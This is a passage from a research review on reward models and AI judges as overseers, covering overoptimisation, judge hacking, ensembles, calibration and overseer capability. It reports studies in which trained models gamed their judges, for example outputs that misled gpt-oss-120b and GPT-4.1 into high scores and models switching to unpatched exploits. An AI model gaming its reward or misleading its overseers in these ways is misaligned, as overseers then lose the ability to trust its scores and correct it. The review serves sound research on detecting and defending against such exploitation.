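R is the gold judge's average score minus the starting model's score, so it begins at zero. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. α describes how fast real quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both are fitted to the data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models.

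For an example of best-of-n, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Responses drawn (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 responses, and beyond about 150 each extra response makes the final choice slightly worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

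In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and its height there is β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and the whole gain is gone by the time d reaches 7.4. When the team varied only the size of the reward model, α stayed almost the same, while β fell steadily as the reward models grew. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5. A larger reward model therefore allows more training and a better result, but the score still declines if training continues past the peak.

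Such a decline requires errors that grow as outputs become less like the overseer's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors alone can't cause the decline. If an overseer's score were real quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scored two points above average would be one point better than average in expectation. Choosing higher-scoring responses would still improve quality on average, but by only half as much as the score increased.

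### Larger judges without reasoning

Liu and colleagues, whose Qwen3-8B experiment separated the effects of training and thinking time, also trained models against such judges. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters to reproduce these scores without reasoning. They then used each of these smaller judges to train three supervised models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

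Most of the supervised models eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed, whatever the judge's size. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and collapsed later, as Gao and colleagues had also found. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers often add to prevent this problem, did not help at any of the four strengths the team tried.

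Size has a similar effect on general judges without specialised training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems against prompted judges. The judges saw no reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. The table shows the results for a 0.5B supervised model that solved 33% of the test problems at the start. The middle column shows how far the judge's false acceptance rate had moved from its starting value towards 100%.

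| Judge | Rise in false acceptances, share of the possible rise | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 83% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 85% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge did better. But the 7B OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3B Qwen one, so the choice of family can matter as much as doubling the size. By the end, the 1B OLMo judge accepted almost every answer from a model that could solve almost nothing. The larger judges failed in less obvious ways. For example, while training a 1.5B model, the 7B Qwen judge accepted a solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

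None of these judges made the 0.5B model clearly better at the test problems. The judges aren't the only reason, because rewards based on the true answers brought no clear improvement either. For the 1.5B model, rewards based on the true answers raised accuracy by about five points, more than any judge's rewards did.

Larger and newer judges also do better on long, open-ended answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to answer medical and scientific questions. A prompted judge checked each answer against a list of points written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of points it credited. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. The team then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 about the points the judge had newly credited during each stretch of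 training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical points that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended. Neither judge had specialised training, but GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is not, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. Size was also a poor predictor of the judges' initial accuracy. On the medical points, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models 90% of the time, compared with 62% for Qwen3-30B.

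However, a better judge can't make up for an incomplete list of points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, notes that after a model was trained with the strong judge, frontier models that did not see the list still preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate and less concise. The judge had mostly graded each point correctly, but the list left out much of what makes an answer good.

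### What reasoning changed

Liu and colleagues' main finding concerns judges that reason before they score, which they trained in two stages. First, through a form of distillation, the judge learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores. Then reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. The table shows how closely these and other judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on fixed examples, and how the gold score changed when models were trained against each judge.

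| Judge | Agreement on fixed examples | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to the end |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to the end |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium length | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, but usually short of the top |
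| 8B, distilled reasoning, short | 79.9 | Overoptimised |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Overoptimised |

Agreement on fixed examples is almost useless for predicting these outcomes. The 14B judge with scoring guides had the highest agreement and failed, while a 4B judge with lower agreement seemed to succeed. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement but had very different outcomes. Both reason and have specialised training, so the difference came from distillation. Among the distilled 8B judges, only the length of the reasoning varied, and longer reasoning gave better results.

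Reasoning alone did not help much. When the original Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge without specialised training, the supervised models quickly earned higher scores from it but improved very little according to gpt-oss-120b. A distilled 1.7B judge slowed the decline but did not stop it, so a judge also seems to need a minimum size.

The gold scores rose oddly, though, climbing slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shooting up. The team read 100 outputs from the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b into giving high scores, not to write better answers. They changed gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about this behaviour, but it still failed to detect it.

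The same outputs misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. As the judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark, it preferred the 8B Llama model's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 on that part of the benchmark. Another Llama model, trained against an 8B judge that compared pairs of responses, came within a point of o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts by similar means. The models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the outcome also depends on the supervised model.

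The most likely explanation is that a judge that learns the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, also learns its blind spots. A model that exploits the small judge then exploits gpt-oss-120b too, and the gold score keeps rising. A judge trained without that reasoning has flaws that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold score can reveal when a model exploits them. If this is right, the experiment shows that distilled reasoning makes a small judge a much closer copy of a large one, but not that it makes the small judge better at telling good answers from bad ones when a model is trained against it. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that some of these blind spots are common to many models.

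### Defences

The most studied defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the team trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. This costs far less than training one larger model from scratch. They compared three ways to turn the five scores into a reward:

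mean = the average of the five scores

worst case = the lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = the average − λ × the variance of the five scores

λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Suppose one response gets scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 4.9, and another gets 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5. The first has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, only because one reward model badly overrates it. The worst-case rule ranks the second higher, by 1.4 to 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted rule also ranks it higher, by 1.50 to 0.59.

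Coste and colleagues used a 7B gold judge and reversed a quarter of the training labels in some tests, because human labellers disagree about that often. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, while averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement. The gains from ensembles added to those from larger reward models.

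An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but every member still overrated some kinds of bad output. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an ensemble of four general models from different developers, including the supervised model itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but the supervised model's accuracy on school mathematics still improved only early on, then fell while its reward kept rising. That ensemble averaged its members' scores, the weakest of Coste and colleagues' three rules, so a worst-case rule might have done better.

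Another option is to retrain the overseer during the run, on the outputs that the supervised model has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers divide the distance d into k equal parts and train a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score in reinforcement learning becomes

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The gain is β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, a single reward model would leave the gold score at 0.98, well past its peak, and retraining once halfway (k = 2) would raise it to 2.71. These figures are predictions, not measurements, and they assume that α and β stay the same after every round and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit.

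Fixing one flaw at a time seems to help less. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by giving no reward for one pattern that the model would otherwise have exploited. In at least three of these runs, the model instead exploited the pattern with the highest remaining exposure. Liu and colleagues instructed their judges to follow rules against manipulative outputs that the team had seen in early runs, but the supervised models still found outputs that worked.

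Broader retraining looks more promising. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7B verifier retrained with 20,000 added negative examples resisted empty answers that much larger general judges often accepted. It agreed with people about as well as a similar verifier trained without those examples. But the team tested the improved verifier on fixed answers and did not train a model against it. It is also unclear how best to choose new examples for labelling. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), an earlier study found that choosing examples on which an ensemble disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

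Developers can also stop training before the damage outweighs the gains, if they can tell when that is. The training reward doesn't show them when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end in all of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. They found another signal that needs no outside judge. They let the supervised model see the list of points for a question, collected its answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the list. This likelihood rises as the model learns what good answers contain. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the frontier models. Checking the Checkers also mentions an auditing agent that flagged all six exploited runs in one study without seeing the judge. Other defences adjust the reward for the overseer's confidence or send doubtful cases to a stronger judge.

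### What bought robustness

Size is the most consistent predictor of how well a judge holds up. Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang all compared judges of different sizes within a family, and in each case the larger ones failed later or less completely. None of the three found a size at which judges stopped failing, but the largest judge without reasoning in these comparisons had only 14B parameters. A frontier model might hold up much longer.

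Results for specialised training are mixed and seem to depend on the task. Of the few overseers Lyu and colleagues compared, the most robust was a specialised verifier with only 0.5B parameters, but it had a reference answer and a narrow job, which leave a supervised model few ways to exploit it. Liu and colleagues' judges of general quality had neither, and those that scored without reasoning all failed. Their distilled judges worked only after specialised training, but that training taught them to imitate the same model that the experiment used to judge success.

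Having the judge reason before answering had the largest effect in any of these experiments, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. Reasoning helped only when the judge had copied a stronger judge's reasoning at length, and even then the Llama model's high scores came from outputs that misled both that stronger judge and GPT-4.1. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by contrast, models trained against judges that answered without reasoning first did better in seven of eight matched settings.

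None of these teams trained the same model separately against a small specialised verifier and a frontier judge, the comparison developers would most like to see. Until somebody does, a rising score from a stronger judge is weak evidence that training is going well, especially if that judge also labelled the overseer's training data. Liu and colleagues discovered what had happened only by reading the outputs.

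## Can the overseer's confidence be believed?

An overseer's confidence is usually unreliable until someone has checked it against labelled examples of the work it will judge. A correction fitted on one kind of material can make the confidence less reliable on another. Specialised verifiers and general judges both have this problem. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the calibration of a small trained verifier and a frontier judge on the same data, so it is unclear which kind is better calibrated.

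Developers need to know how sure an overseer is so they can decide which of its verdicts to check further. If verdicts given with more than 90% confidence are right 98% of the time, developers can accept those and send the rest to a person or a stronger judge. They may also want to compare scores across prompts, for example to pick the best thousand responses out of a million, and this requires a score of 0.8 to mean the same for a history question as for a proof.

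### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right.

ECE = sum over all bins of (verdicts in the bin / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for ten verdicts in two bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
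|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, so the result depends partly on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries.

An accurate judge can be badly calibrated. One that is right 95% of the time but always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.35. A well-calibrated judge can also be uninformative. If a judge is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every verdict, its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. Another judge, also right 70% of the time, might report 90% confidence on half of its verdicts and 50% on the other half, and be right at those rates. Its ECE is also 0, but rechecking only the less confident half would find five-sixths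 of its errors.

These judges also differ in their Brier and ranking scores. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the first judge scores 0.21 and the second 0.17. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first judge scores 0.50, the same as guessing, and the second scores 0.74. Deferral depends mainly on ranking, while comparison across prompts depends on calibration.

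### Where the confidence comes from

A scalar reward model's confidence is the difference between two scores. A single score is not a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, notes that it needs a separate calibration step before it can be used as one. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) took single scores from Skywork's newer 8B model and applied the formula that normally converts score differences into probabilities. The resulting probabilities of being correct averaged 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

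The difference between two scores is more useful, but it needs rescaling. The usual method fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled pairs:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × difference + b)))

In the apples problem, the 8B model's difference of 22.9 implied a one in 8.6 billion chance of error. With a = 0.1 and b = 0, the same difference would give a confidence of 91%. *WildReward* (2026) fitted such a curve for its reward model, using half of the ordinary pairs in RM-Bench. The curve was well calibrated on the other half, and accuracy was higher when the difference was larger. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so this doesn't show that the curve would work elsewhere.

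A general judge that has to answer A or B assigns a probability to each token, such as 0.85 and 0.15. Reading these probabilities takes no extra computation, but not every company provides them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never provided them for its Claude models and that Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The probabilities are also less informative when a judge reasons first, probably because the reasoning has largely settled the verdict before the judge writes it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested a measure based on token probabilities on seven reasoning judges. The measure's ranking scores on JudgeBench ranged from 0.44 to 0.64.

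Any judge that writes text can state its confidence as a percentage. Older studies found these percentages too high and clustered on round numbers. Hsiao used a prompt to warn the judge that it had been consistently overconfident in the past and to tell it to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% when it checked claims against source texts. Newer models kept nearly all of their balanced accuracy with this prompt, but older ones such as GPT-4.1 lost some. On recent GPT models, stated confidence was also more reliable than token probabilities for subjective questions, contrary to the usual advice.

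The reliability of stated confidence still varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses general multiple-choice questions rather than judging tasks, reports Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (lower is better). Larger models and those that reasoned longer generally scored better, but newer models did not always improve on older ones.

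Another option is to ask the same judge several times. If eight of ten calls prefer A, the confidence is 80%. This takes ten times the compute, and it measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge with a fixed blind spot can give the same wrong verdict all ten times. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests, repeated calls made Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident. Naik and colleagues found that small and frontier proof judges differ in how often they contradict themselves, so 80% agreement can mean different things for different models.

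Agreement between different judges is stronger evidence only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares judges on 1,178 pairs from RewardBench. Errors by frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 among smaller open models. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs, both will be wrong on 1% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on 4.8% if the correlation is 0.42. Frontier judges make fewer errors, but a second one adds less reassurance than it would if its errors were independent of the first's.

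Labelled examples can show how much weight to give each judge's vote. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the votes of 174 reward models on RewardBench 2 and calibrated the result on half of the data. On the other half, keeping all 174 gave better probabilities than keeping the five most accurate. The log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, was 0.006 with all 174 and 0.013 with the five. Weak judges helped because their disagreement marked the difficult cases. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because its votes can be reversed.

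### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a judge's verdict is right. It is trained on the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and training it doesn't change the judge. The probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results to get its estimate.

Radharapu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of eight reasoning judges. Three were general models with prompts, three were the same models after specialised training as judges, and two were general models that activate only part of the network for each token. They trained each probe to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts from PPE, a collection of real prompts with pairs of responses. They then tested the probes on new PPE examples and on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and the original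 RewardBench.

The table shows ECE in percentage points for the six judges that form matched pairs. The PPE columns cover pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct.

| Judge | PPE, stated | PPE, probe | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 17.4 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 8B, trained | 21.3 | 6.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.0 |
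| Qwen 32B, prompted | 10.8 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 32B, trained | 10.5 | 3.9 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 13.1 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 70B, trained | 7.4 | 1.8 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 14.0 |

The two models in each pair are the same size, so comparing them isolates the effect of specialised training. Training did not consistently improve calibration. It made the 70B judge more accurate on every data set in the study, but made the judge's stated confidence less well calibrated on JudgeBench and RewardBench.

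The probes were much better calibrated than stated confidence on PPE and JudgeBench, but worse on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier (average accuracy is 86%, compared with 67% on JudgeBench), so a judge that is always very confident looks well calibrated there. The probes were trained on harder material and were too cautious on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is an advantage when accepting a wrong verdict has serious consequences. That is reasonable, but caution also means sending more correct verdicts for review.

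The probes were also not much better at picking out errors. On JudgeBench, the prompted 70B judge's ranking score was 0.58 with either method, although the probe nearly halved its ECE. For five of the seven judges with published ranking scores, the two methods differed by less than 0.02. The probes seem mainly to have lowered confidence to a more realistic level, which does little to show which verdicts need checking.

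A probe needs only one call to the judge, so it takes about a tenth as much compute as asking the judge ten times. But it requires access to the judge's activations, which outside developers don't have for closed frontier models. It may also need retraining whenever the judge changes.

### Training a model on calibrated scores

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a calibrated overseer gives better training results. Their judge is based on Qwen3.8-27B, with a trained output layer that assigns probabilities to listed options instead of writing text. It was trained to make general decisions, but not on reward-model data. Given a problem and a response, but no reference answer, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct.

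The researchers corrected the overseer's confidence in two ways before using it. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, to cancel any preference for the first option. They then fitted a two-parameter correction on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept it fixed during training. The supervised model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics problems for 100 steps, and only the reward differed between runs.

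| Source of the reward | Test problems solved (%) | ECE on the supervised model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | – |
| Random rewards | 72.8 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted, token probabilities | 75.5 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | – |

The two judges had the same size and the same corrections, and neither reasoned before judging, so the comparison isolates the effect of training a model to make decisions. That training almost halved the ECE on the 25,600 answers the supervised model wrote during the run. But the two resulting models differed by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produces a better model. It does show that a well-calibrated judge can replace the answer key on these problems.

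The training method may explain why calibration made so little difference. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so an error that raises every score for a prompt by the same amount cancels out. 57% of the groups of answers were all right or all wrong, and the model could learn little from either judge's scores in these groups.

The judge's average score stayed four to six points below the true share of correct answers throughout, and the model showed no sign of having learned to exploit the judge. This was a mild test because the judge was about 15 times the size of the supervised model, and training was shorter than in the longest runs by Liu and colleagues, which lasted 1,200 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each set-up only once, on one model and one subject.

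The judge's calibration was worse on harder problems. In another run, the supervised model trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The labelled answers used for the correction had come from problems of mixed difficulty. After training, the model solved 74.1% of the test problems. A model trained on the same hard problems with the answer key solved 75.3%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

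### Does a correction carry over?

The most common corrections adjust the log-odds of a confidence p, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a fitted number T. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 50% stays at 50%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also shift every confidence up or down.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such a correction still works in a new domain. Thirteen general judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct, across eight domains including school mathematics, code and summaries. They fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, domains and answering model. The table covers the eight main judges, which have 1.1B to 7B parameters. Its last column shows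 how often a correction gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

| Correction | ECE in the new domain | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – |
| Platt scaling from another domain | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | 0.254 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably carries over less well because the constant it adds partly reflects how often answers were correct in the old domain. Platt scaling fitted on another domain did even more harm to stronger judges, whose original confidence was better. Among four judges with 7B to 9B parameters, it made 55% of cases worse. For the only frontier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount. With only 40 answers per domain, results for individual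 cases are noisy, but on average it worked better to collect a few labels from the new domain.

Comparing how often answers are correct in the two domains does not reliably show whether a correction will carry over. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 25% and the other half 75%, and both scores are accurate in the old domain. They are still accurate in one new domain, but in another, 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and only 25% of the high-scoring ones. Half of all answers are correct in each of the three domains, but the calibration error is 0 in the first new domain and 0.5 in the second. In the audit, the size of the difference in accuracy between domains had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

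Better calibration can also lead to worse decisions if nobody changes the threshold. Afrin and Shihab applied a Platt correction fitted on all the other domains but still accepted answers with a score of at least 50%. The correction lowered many scores without improving their ranking, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and deferrals rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

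Some judges' confidence carries over to new subjects better than others'. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied their mathematics correction to four other subjects without new labels. In all four, it lowered the decision model's ECE and raised the prompted version's. Both are built on the same 27B model, so in this case specialised training made the confidence carry over better. The decision model was still overconfident on code, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 90% were correct. With 100 labelled code answers, its ECE on code fell from 0.142 to 0.090.

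Correcting a judge's confidence with a few labels from the right domain does not always work either. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each of three benchmarks, using a few dozen labelled examples per benchmark. On new examples, the corrections improved the judge's probabilities on one benchmark and made them worse on the other two. Developers therefore need some labelled examples to fit a correction and others to test it.

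People who only want to know what share of a model's answers is correct can avoid this problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction based on the judge's error rates:

true share correct = (share passed − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

If a judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10% passes 60% of answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. This method still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the two error rates stay the same. It corrects the overall figure but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

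### The missing comparison

Li and colleagues came closest to comparing a cheap overseer's confidence with a frontier judge's. They tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text, against GPT-6 and other judges. GPT-6 ran at its low reasoning setting and output its probabilities as text. The Brier scores here add the squared errors for both options, so they are double what the earlier example's method would give.

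| Measure | RewardBench, JEV | RewardBench, GPT-6 | JudgeBench, JEV | JudgeBench, GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.297 | 0.095 |
| Ranking score | 0.875 | 0.894 | 0.745 | 0.907 |
| Verdicts with at least 90% confidence that were wrong | 2.1% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 2.0% |

On ordinary preferences, JEV's confidence was about as good as GPT-6's. On JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work out the answer, GPT-6's was much better. JEV's confidence was also less useful when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style. On a set of open-ended responses with no source text to check against, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%.

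JEV takes instructions for any kind of decision, however, so it is not a specialised verifier. The study did include an 8B Skywork reward model and used the difference between its scores to decide which pairs to pass to GPT-6. But the study left the reward model out of the Brier scores and other measures of probability quality.

Agnihotri and Kapoor converted Skywork's scores into probabilities and compared them with those of two 27B judges after giving each overseer the same 100 labels. The table shows Brier scores, which are comparable only within a row.

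| Benchmark | Skywork reward model, 8B | Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | Decision model, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, single answers | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

The small verifier did better than the prompted judge on all four benchmarks, though only slightly on PPE. After the correction, every overseer had an ECE below 0.08, so the differences come mostly from how well they tell good answers from bad ones. These results are encouraging for small verifiers, but the prompted judge was not a frontier model and did not reason before judging.

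Adding a frontier judge to such a test would not be enough by itself, because most benchmarks are too small to compare the calibration of accurate models. *The Verification Tax* (2026) gives a lower limit on the differences in calibration that a test can detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ (L × error rate / number of examples)^(1/3)

L describes how abruptly the calibration gap can change with confidence. If L = 1 and a judge is wrong on 7% of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the limit is about 0.06, which is as large as many of the differences researchers want to measure. Because of the cube root, halving it takes eight times as many labelled examples.

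## Must the overseer be as capable as the system it checks?

The overseer can be less capable than the system it checks if errors break rules that it can test directly. On most other work, weaker overseers make more mistakes, and they miss more errors as the supervised model improves. An overseer will also pass mistakes that it tends to make itself, and a small verifier trained on a large model's verdicts probably shares many of that model's mistakes. Nearly all the evidence comes from general models prompted to judge, so it is more informative about the effects of an overseer's strength and model family than about the effects of specialised training.

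### When checking is easier than producing

The case for weak overseers rests on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Solving a hard sudoku, for example, can take a long search with many dead ends, but checking the completed grid takes 27 short tests, one for each row, column and three-by-three box, plus a comparison with the printed clues. The checker needs no skill at solving sudoku, no matter how clever the solver was.

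Checking each step may not be enough when an argument splits into many cases. If the argument handles five cases correctly and leaves out a sixth, every step may look sound. To notice the omission, the checker has to work out which cases exist, and that may be the hardest part of the problem.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. GPT-4o counted the 25 pairs of odd primes but missed the case in which both pick 2, so it answered 25/36 instead of 26/36. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the answer. Yet Qwen could solve the problem. When Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up the wrong ones and answered 1, Qwen rejected the answer and worked out the correct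 one.

The argument for weak overseers assumes that every error leaves a trace the overseer can test for without redoing the work, and that errors stay just as visible when the supervised model gets better.

How well the first assumption holds depends on the task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 general models on nine tasks and measured how much checking helped:

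verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions its overseer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points, which is roughly the improvement from drawing new solutions until the overseer accepts one. Gains were larger on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on science and general knowledge. Checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it, so an overseer that doesn't know a fact can do little to check it.

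Checking can also take less computation than solving. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to check a small model's mathematics and 482 to solve the problems itself.

### Hard problems and strong models

The 15 models in Zhou and colleagues' study judged one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges reasoned before each verdict and had no reference answer. The team measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it in 64 attempts each.

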